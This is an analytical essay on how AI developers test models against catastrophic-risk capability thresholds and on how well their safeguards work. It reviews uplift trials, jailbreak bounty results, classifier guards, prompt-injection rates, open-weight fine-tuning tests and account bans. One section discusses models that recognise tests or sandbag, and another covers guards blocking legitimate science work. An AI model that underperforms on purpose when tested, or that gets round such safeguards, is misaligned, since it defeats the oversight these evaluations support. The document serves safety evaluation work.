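A threshold applies to one model and one kind of severe harm at a time, so a developer could approve many small contributions that are dangerous together. How serious this is depends on what the contributions are.

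Small improvements can multiply within a single attack. Suppose building a weapon takes five steps and a novice has a 20% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03%. If a model doubles the chance at every step, the overall chance rises to about 1%, which is 32 times as high. Tests of individual steps might show only moderate help on each. But if the novice has no chance of completing one step alone and the model cannot help with it, the overall chance remains zero.

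Developers therefore need to test the whole path and identify its bottlenecks, as Anthropic committed to doing in version 2.2. The same concern applies to cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) found that AI's use across the stages of an attack was a greater danger than its ability to develop software exploits at scale. This use let attackers work faster and more widely with fewer resources.

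Adding up the risk across companies is harder because it depends on whether their models attract different attackers. In the first example, ten similar models would cause 20 expected deaths if each attracted its own 200 attackers. If the same 200 people chose among the ten, the total would stay near two, unless they could combine the models' answers to do something that no single model allowed. Adding a few domains with equally tiny risks would also leave the total small. Anthropic's Risk Reports include an overall assessment across its models and the main threats, but they cover only catastrophic risks.

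The objection is strongest for common crimes, where *N* is very large. If a model gave 10 million attempted frauds an extra 1% chance of success, and each success cost the victim $1,000, the added loss would be $100 million, though no single fraud would come near a catastrophic threshold. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity partly accounts for volume, because it includes removing bottlenecks that limit the scale of existing attacks. Google's equivalent covers only high-impact attacks, and Anthropic's 2023 policy excluded harm from broader social processes in which AI played an indirect part.

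Developers reply that their usage policies and other ordinary safeguards deal with these harms. That is a reasonable division of labour, but the inability argument does not justify light safeguards against them, because a model below every threshold can already write a convincing fraudulent message. Protection has to come from the model's refusals and the developer's monitoring and enforcement.

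## How a developer shows that a model is below the threshold

The inability argument depends on testing, because nobody can directly observe that a model is unable to help someone make a weapon. A developer tests the model under conditions at least as favourable as an attacker would have. If the model does badly, the developer infers that an attacker would gain little from it. Outside researchers have questioned that inference since 2024, and their evidence is mixed.

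### Anthropic's procedure

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025 until the policy was rewritten in February 2026, set four requirements for a full assessment. Anthropic had to begin with threat models, because without them a developer could test thoroughly for the wrong thing. Threat models describe who might attack, how, which steps would normally stop them, and what harm would follow. Anthropic also had to make a compelling case that it had not overlooked any threat carrying substantial risk.

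Anthropic needed strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. It had to explain the results and check that failures came from the model's limits rather than flaws in the test. A model may fail a test because a software tool crashed or because the model gave the right answer in the wrong format, and an attacker could easily fix either problem.

The tests also had to draw out as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could, a process called elicitation. Anthropic assumed that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, so it tested helpful-only versions. It also had to consider the fine-tuning, expert prompting and scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and helps it work through long tasks) available to an attacker. At a minimum, it fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

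The last requirement was a forecast of how much further training and better elicitation would improve the model's results before the next full assessment. Such forecasts matter because developers keep selling a model long after testing it. Anthropic kept its forecasts informal because it considered the underlying research questions unresolved.

Anthropic put all this into a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether the model was far enough below the thresholds. They had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before release but did not need their approval. If a model was only just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training until the ASL-3 measures were ready. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had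 to treat the model as above it.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had fallen short of its own standard because they lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models' capabilities was low, and it began to track such gaps.

OpenAI also tests a helpful-only version of its model, using its most capable settings and best scaffolding, but it requires expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluations only if its Safety Advisory Group asks for them. Google DeepMind builds its safety margin into the alert threshold, whereas Anthropic relied on a forecast. For AI research, Google DeepMind may also use evidence of how much its models speed up its own work, because it does not expect any outside group to try harder than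 it does to get such speedups.

### Models that skip the full assessment

Not every release goes through this process. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met this standard if its effective compute, as measured by automated tests in the risky domains, had increased at least fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it.

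Under this rule, Anthropic could not avoid a full assessment indefinitely by improving its models in small steps, because it had to compare each new model with the last one it had fully assessed rather than the last one it had released. If each new model had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the third would have about 3.4 times as much as the last fully assessed model and be exempt, but the fourth would have about 5.1 times as much and need a full assessment. The six-month limit covered improvements that Anthropic could not yet express as effective compute. The limit was three months until October 2024, when Anthropic extended it to avoid rushed testing, having finished one round three days late.

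OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model that it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below High, unless there is reason to believe that the new model is significantly more capable than the original. This exemption is usually sensible, since a small model trained on a larger one's answers tends to be weaker overall. But fine-tuning on specialised data can improve a model in one subject without changing its general scores, and the developer may not notice unless it tests that subject. The exemption now matters mainly for AI self-improvement, because OpenAI's recent models are already at High or above in the other two categories.

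Google asks whether a new version of a model has meaningful new abilities or materially better performance, and whether the change could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It considers the model's origin, size, the types of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and may also run a light version of its dangerous-capability tests. Google can apply the same check to non-frontier models, and it may skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as one to a small group of trusted testers. General benchmarks can miss a specialised gain, so Anthropic's trigger had the advantage of measuring progress in the risky domains directly.

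### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its procedure to two models it released together. It put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 but kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The threshold was the ability to give significant help with CBRN weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.

Anthropic's own tests for weapons risks covered only biology. For chemical weapons, it relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. It worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear and radiological risks but does not publish those results.

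In the central experiment, a bioweapons acquisition trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for obtaining a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a rubric covering the main steps. The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Every participant made at least one critical error.

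| Test | Anthropic's marks | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition trial, score relative to control | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% indicates it | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge questions answered better than experts | More than 80% of 33 | 17 | 17 |
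| Virology troubleshooting questions | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

Both models were below the trial's lower mark of 2.8, which corresponds to a score of about 70%. Opus 4 scored about 7 percentage points below that and Sonnet 4 about 28. Anthropic moved Opus 4 to ASL-3 because its result of 2.53 was too close to 2.8, given how rough the measurement was.

The upper mark makes less sense. Five times the control score of 25% is 125%, and Anthropic's alternative mark, a raw gain of 0.8, would have required 105%. If scores stopped at 100%, no model could have reached either mark. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, pointed out the problem with the fivefold mark and noted that Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores. They still thought the ASL-3 decision was largely justified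 because the available evidence could not rule out the danger.

With such small groups, it matters whether the ± figures are standard deviations or standard errors. If they are standard deviations, which describe the spread among participants, the 21-point gap between the two models is about 3.7 times its standard error (assuming nine people in each group) and is unlikely to be due to chance. If they are standard errors, the gap is only about 1.2 times its standard error, and chance could easily explain it. Anthropic also used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model, which would make Sonnet 4 look safer than it was. The company planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

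The other results separated the models less clearly. Sonnet 4 scored above the 50% line on both virology tasks, which put it in a middle zone where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation. The models tied on the weapons knowledge questions, though Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable. The most favourable evidence for Sonnet 4 came from Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who spent three days questioning the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, whereas Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to increase harm.

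This is reasonable evidence that Opus 4 was more dangerous than Sonnet 4, and weaker evidence that Sonnet 4 was safe enough for the baseline. Sonnet 4 was close to its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 1.53 times the control and was already under ASL-2. But a developer that clears each model because it resembles the last can gradually cross a threshold without noticing. Anthropic raised this danger in the same document and, for that reason, declined to rely heavily on another biology test. A more cautious company could have given both models the new safeguards, which Anthropic did apply to Sonnet 4.5 when it released that model four months later.

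The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

### Evidence that the line was too high

In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Luca Righetti, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined OpenAI's case for rating o1-preview, an early version of o1, medium for CBRN weapons. This rating meant that the model could help experts but not novices. OpenAI argued that making a weapon took hands-on laboratory skills that a model could not replace. The company was developing a laboratory test of this claim but released the model before finishing the test, and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead.

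Righetti argued that a test must be clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory, and the model must clearly fail it, before the result supports a claim that the model cannot provide such help.

| Test | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 81% | About 79%, with internet access |
| Obscure practical knowledge about biological threats | 69% (near-final version) | Not reported |
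| Planning complex DNA cloning | 39% (near-final version) | 60%, with specialist software |

The model did not clearly fail either of the first two tests. It scored below experts on the third, but that test was designed around professional research and may be harder than some of the work a weapon would require. The model might also help a novice more than its solo score suggests. In an earlier OpenAI test, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help. OpenAI later reported a score of about zero for GPT-4o alone, though it may have changed the questions or the scoring in between.

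Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview had reached the high level, and doubted that OpenAI could either. This does not show that the model was dangerous, but Anthropic's rule would have required stronger safeguards when the evidence was this unclear.

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* found that companies across the industry published test results in 2025 without explaining why those results indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat experts on three of four biology tests and scored close to the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help, but did not explain how it knew they could not already do so. Google reported results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable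 than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous capabilities.

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks companies' safety practices, also found signs of weak elicitation. Meta reported a score of 5% on one set of cyberattack tests, but other researchers got 100% with a better setup. Google DeepMind's score on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it allowed the model several attempts. The site's author acknowledged picking striking examples and noted that Meta's model was not dangerous. But errors this large could easily lead a developer to miss that a model has crossed a threshold.

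Poor reporting makes such errors hard to find. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked companies' reports against 23 criteria for describing a test properly, though not all applied to every test. On their best-described tests, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23 and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report 5 of 19. Companies omit some details of weapons tests deliberately because publishing them can be dangerous, but Ho and Berg doubted that this explained every omission.

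The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about fixing problems in complex virology experiments. The questions often include images and were designed so that people could not simply look up the answers. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model, o3, outperformed 94% of them. OpenAI had classed o3 as below High in biology. Ho and Berg considered this test much more informative than other common biology benchmarks because it covers practical know-how, but were still wary of inferring real uplift from a written test.

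Developers had often treated practical know-how as a barrier to making weapons. Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenged that assumption in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND. As *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains, they argued that such know-how consists of separate abilities, many of which a model can put into words. Their main historical example was Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who carried out difficult chemical syntheses for a bomb without scientific training.

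Brent and McKelvey then questioned Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. They found that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. At the time, OpenAI rated GPT-4o low for CBRN weapons and Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet under ASL-2. The study used only one test case and did not measure how often novices could follow the guidance successfully. Breivik's success shows that an untrained person can do such work, but a single case chosen because it succeeded does not show how many others would fail.

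Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, using only computer-based work. The problems came from eight sets of tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

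The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. The size of the effect is also uncertain because participants knew which group they were in, the available models changed partway through, and a few people found some of the questions online. More importantly, the study tested whether participants could answer questions about experiments, which is different from carrying them out.

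### The trial of novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested laboratory work directly. Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI for relying on written tests, was one of the trial's two senior authors. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless stand-in virus.

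Participants in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4 and o3, without safety classifiers. The main measure was completion of all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), and the difference was not significant.

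Other results suggested a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further on average, with more people than the internet group reaching the step in question for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not originally planned this analysis.

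Records of the participants' work help explain why strong test scores did not lead to success in the laboratory. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, mistakes that are hard for novices to spot. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and the AI users' confidence in the models fell during the trial.

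The trial's main weakness is that few participants finished. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Because the actual rates were so low, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the main result runs from a 76% reduction in the chance of completion to a 2.6-fold increase, so the trial cannot show that the models made no difference.

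The trial may also have differed from a real attack in ways that matter. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a full project, which removed obstacles a real attacker would face. But participants had at most 156 hours and could not study the tasks at home, whereas Anthropic's threat model allowed an attacker up to a year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes major AI developers, helped fund the trial and commented on its design, but had no authority over it.

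Even with these limits, the trial is the best public evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It gives some support to OpenAI's decision to classify o3 as below High, and makes the ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 look more like a precaution than a response to a demonstrated danger. Models of about the same generation had made novices four times as accurate on written tests, so such tests overstate what novices can do in a laboratory. Sara Hooker and co-authors at the AI company Cohere had also reviewed earlier studies and concluded that current models posed no immediate biological risk, although they considered the research immature.

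When a developer is deciding whether a model is below the threshold, failure on a written test is more informative than success. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory, but a high score doesn't show that a model would help. The 2025 trial can't establish whether the much more capable models of late 2026 would help, and Hong and colleagues warned against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

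### Models that recognise tests or underperform

All these methods assume that a model shows its real ability when a developer tests it. It might not, either because it recognises the test and behaves differently or because it deliberately does worse than it can, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI's framework calls for elicitation methods that overcome the problem or, failing that, a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

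Developers can account for refusals by counting them as correct answers, as OpenAI did in its 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, because refusals are visible. This does not work for deliberate mistakes, which look like honest ones, and counting every wrong answer as correct would give every model a perfect score. Testing a helpful-only model does not solve this problem either, because a model that does not refuse may still not try its best.

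The consequences of a model underperforming on tests depend on the risk. If the model gives everyone poor answers about weapons, attackers get poor answers too, although the developer could not count on that lasting. A model that underperforms only when it detects a test is more dangerous, because the developer would apply baseline safeguards to a model that gives real users its full ability. For AI research and loss of control, the model itself may cause the harm, so a model with goals of its own could have a reason to appear less capable.

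Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that existing tests of how well models can act covertly are weak because models probably know when they are being tested, developers may not be drawing out the models' full ability, and models could plausibly be underperforming on purpose. It also thinks that assessments of how models tend to behave are less reliable than developers suggest in their system cards and risk reports. METR broadly agrees with the developers that these assessments are reliable, but is less certain.

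Anthropic no longer relies on capability findings alone for AI research capabilities. Ruling out its lower AI research threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like", so it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the threshold.

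## What baseline safeguards stop

If a developer wrongly places a model below the capability thresholds, the baseline safeguards are the only protection against a serious attack. Refusal training now stops most people who simply ask for harmful help, but it is much less effective against people who keep trying.

### Plain harmful requests

Anthropic ran many of the same tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, which it released under ASL-2, and on its successor, Haiku 5.5. In some tests, both models acted as agents, using tools to run code or operate a computer. Anthropic ran these agent tests without the extra safeguards it adds to its products, so they mainly measure the effects of training.

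| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate election questions refused | 0% | 0.33% |
| Long election conversations handled properly throughout (API) | 93% | 99% |
| Harmful coding requests refused | 66.6% | 84.3% |
| Permitted security requests assisted | 88.7% | 98.9% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 58.9% | 82.6% |
| Attacks through hidden instructions that succeeded within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% |

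Anthropic's election test used 300 legitimate questions and 300 harmful requests, such as requests to spread false information about how to vote. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to every harmful request. In the longer conversations, another AI model played a user who tried over several messages to get Claude to break the rules.

The coding test had 61 requests that violate the usage policy, such as writing malware, and Anthropic ran each one ten times. Haiku 4.5 failed to refuse in about 204 of the 610 runs, and Haiku 5.5 in about 96. Coding agents probably face a harder judgement because malware may closely resemble ordinary software for managing computers, whereas a lie about polling dates is easy to recognise.

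The computer tasks involved surveillance, collecting people's data without permission, spreading harmful content, and large-scale abuse. The inability argument does not cover these harms. Haiku 4.5 refused fewer than six in ten of these tasks, even though the requests were not disguised.

Larger models were not consistently better. On the coding test, Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than Haiku 5.5, while Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5%. Newer models can also be worse in particular areas. In Anthropic's API tests, Opus 5.5 responded harmlessly to 95.64% of requests that could encourage disordered eating, compared with 96.89% for Opus 5.

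Models can get better at handling harmful requests without refusing more legitimate ones. Haiku 5.5 refused harmful coding requests more often than its predecessor and also helped with permitted ones more often. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. However, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more acceptable ones.

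The test of hidden instructions covers a different danger, attacks on the user. For example, an attacker might hide text in an email telling an AI agent to forward the user's private messages. Training has reduced this risk sharply but unevenly. Attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in 0.2% of coding cases within 15 attempts, compared with 24.4% of cases in which the model operated a computer through its screen.

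### Refusal training against jailbreaks

The *Constitutional Classifiers* study is the most direct comparison of the baseline with the next level of protection. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective attacks then known and some designed to defeat classifiers, and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ASL-2 model. With refusal training alone, 86% of the attempts succeeded, and adding classifier guards reduced that to 4.4%.

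To build the guards, the researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they called a constitution. They used a helpful-only model to generate example prompts and answers from the list, then varied these by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak styles. They trained two classifiers on the resulting examples, one for prompts and one that predicts from a partial answer whether the complete answer will be harmful.

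The 86% figure applies to a collection of strong attacks, not ordinary traffic, but it shows how little refusal training could do against someone who knew how to attack it. If each attempt succeeded independently at the measured rate, a person seeking ten separate answers would need about 12 attempts on average against refusal training alone and about 227 against the guarded model.

Real attempts are not independent, because a jailbreak that works on one question often works on others. *Constitutional Classifiers* therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks. According to the paper, a novice trying to make a weapon would need accurate, detailed answers to most of the questions that arose, and would be unable to check the answers.

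The researchers also had people try to jailbreak an earlier, stricter prototype. They invited 405 people to a bounty programme, which offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and 183 took an active part. Participants had to extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

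No participant obtained all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and nobody obtained more than six with a similar level of detail to that model. Participants still obtained some harmful information, and the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The human test is therefore stronger evidence for the general method than for the cheaper version that followed.

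For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack an online model protected by safeguards. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants later did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a real service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weakness.

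The 2026 version did better. In 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, Anthropic found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. It also found that some jailbreaks make the model less capable, lowering its score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may therefore still receive poor advice, although the size of the drop varied, and a better jailbreak might avoid most of it.

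A month later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which it said worked against the best-defended systems. Classifier guards can make attacks much harder, but these results give no reason to think they make attacks impossible.

Refusal training has also improved since the 2025 study. In OpenAI's tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests used a different set of attacks, so the results are not directly comparable with the 14% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked. OpenAI made the improvement for a model with Critical cyber capability, and its framework does not require the same work on a model below High.

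### What stronger guards block by mistake

Adding classifier guards everywhere would stop more jailbreaks, but it would most hurt people who work in the guarded subjects. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with broad guards, it said more than 95% of sessions never triggered them.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that the model's guards blocked nearly all of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of them, including science questions that the guards had flagged as biology or cybersecurity.

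These figures are compatible because most customers rarely ask about either subject, and a test made up of difficult science questions is an unusual workload. Still, they show why a developer might hesitate to put the same guards on a model it has good reason to think is harmless.

### Differences between developers and subjects

AISI has tested leading AI systems since November 2023 and published its first public analysis of the trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. AISI's testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they examined. The UK government said that the time they took to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a fortyfold increase.

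The improvement was uneven. Protection varied substantially between developers and types of misuse, according to a summary by the industry association techUK. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* reports that vulnerabilities remained particularly common outside heavily defended areas such as biological misuse.

Biology is also where Anthropic and OpenAI first added safeguards for models above their thresholds. Much of the improvement AISI measured may therefore have come from those safeguards, so it is weaker evidence about subjects that still depend mainly on refusal training. A single robustness score can hide this difference, because a model might resist expert attacks for hours on questions about pathogens but fail much sooner on questions about fraud.

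AISI's times also apply to skilled testers. An amateur might need much longer to find a jailbreak, but would need little skill to copy someone else's. How quickly a developer finds and fixes known jailbreaks can therefore matter as much as how long the first one takes to discover.

### Bans and detection after the fact

Monitoring and bans deal with misuse that isn't apparent from any single prompt. They can also catch someone whose jailbreak worked, although by then the person already has the answer.

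Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That was about eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals and 0.4% of the number of bans.

It is hard to tell from these totals how much harm Anthropic prevented. They include accounts banned for breaking the terms of service or the rules on supported countries, as well as for harmful use. The totals come without the number of active accounts or an estimate of the misuse Anthropic missed. The rise could reflect more abuse, better detection or more customers, and may well reflect all three. The low number of successful appeals is mildly reassuring about wrongful bans, but many people who lose an account may not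 appeal.

Child protection provides clearer evidence of what detection adds. In the same half-year, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. It identified the material in 12,614 of them by hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. A classifier for previously unknown material led to another 2,018. Unlike a refusal, a report can prompt an investigation of the person who uploaded the file.

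A banned user can usually return with a new account, so bans are most useful when new accounts are expensive or the user needs to keep one for a long time. Determined organisations can open very many accounts. Forkast reports that Anthropic has publicly complained of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in a dispute over the distillation of its models. If each account had yielded only 100 useful answers before Anthropic closed it, the total would have been 2.4 million.

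Bans work better when the other safeguards are strong, because an attacker then needs more attempts and leaves a longer record for the developer to notice. In the earlier example, obtaining ten answers took about 227 attempts against the guarded model and about 12 against the model with refusal training alone. An attacker who needs only 12 attempts could finish before anyone looked. OpenAI combines the two protections by treating accounts it considers higher risk more cautiously.

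### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans no longer apply, much as if the weights had been stolen. Users can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot recall it after discovering a dangerous ability.

The case for releasing such a model therefore depends almost entirely on the finding that it is below the threshold. The developer has to show that the model would be safe even after an attacker modified it, which is harder than showing that the released version is safe. Fine-tuning can also teach the model new skills.

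Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could make them in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on them while it browsed the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent to solve capture-the-flag challenges.

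The modified models still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in both subjects. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, had not reached High even after this training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

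This was a much better test than measuring the ordinary model and assuming that attackers could not remove its refusals. OpenAI has better training methods than most attackers, so it probably came closer to the worst case than they could have at the time. But training methods improve, and people will be able to apply later ones to the same weights, so the study gives a good estimate of what attackers could do in 2025 and a less certain one of what they could eventually do.

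The result also depends on OpenAI's judgement of o3, which scored well on virology tests but did not clearly help novices in the laboratory trial. Placing gpt-oss below o3 is therefore fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss would not have enabled many novices, but it does not show that the help from gpt-oss was negligible.

The comparison with other open-weight models is weaker evidence of safety because the baseline can rise with each release, allowing small increases in capability to add up. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss might marginally increase the biological capabilities available in open-weight models but did not substantially advance them.

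Meta, which made its Llama models widely available for download, has also set tiers by how much a model would help someone cause a catastrophe. The lowest tier in its 2025 framework was moderate risk. According to TheCable, this tier covered models that do not significantly advance a harmful scenario, and Meta would still adopt safeguards suited to how it planned to release them. Few safeguards suit a downloadable model, because users can remove any that Meta trains into it.

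Meta has since changed the general test behind its thresholds. Under its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under its current policy, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, the test is whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one. The new wording is stricter for open releases, because a model might not uniquely enable an attack if a rival's model could do the same, but it could still contribute substantially.

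When Google DeepMind assesses a model that has reached a TCL, it can consider how widely it will release the model, but it accepts less capable models solely on the finding that they have not reached a TCL. If Google published the weights of such a model, the decision to accept it would be sound only if that finding remained true after other people fine-tuned the model.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

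A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Unlike an account ban, this protection stays with the model after someone downloads it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro after tests showed that an earlier model's refusals gave little protection.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the earlier model, Kimi K3, around its release in July 2026 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks but ahead of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations, so its usefulness to an attacker was limited by its ability, and its successor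 was more capable.

Moonshot removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning environments, while keeping general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released model scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The released model still did better than its predecessor.

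The filtered model failed 19% of the problems, up from 9.5% without filtering, but still kept about nine-tenths of the unfiltered version's score. This is a modest reduction for someone who needs only one working exploit. Filtering out much more of this ability may be hard without harming general programming ability, since finding a software flaw takes many of the same skills as fixing one. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

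Others may be able to restore what Moonshot left out of Kimi's training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but that fine-tuning might undo its effects. Protein models differ greatly from language models, so this is only indirect evidence about Kimi. But material on hacking is widely available, and a model that already programs well may need relatively little of it to learn hacking.

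Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It had said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a weak limit, because the most capable closed models have classifier guards and their developers can ban users. An open-weight model could match a closed one without extending the frontier and still give attackers abilities that they could not easily use before.

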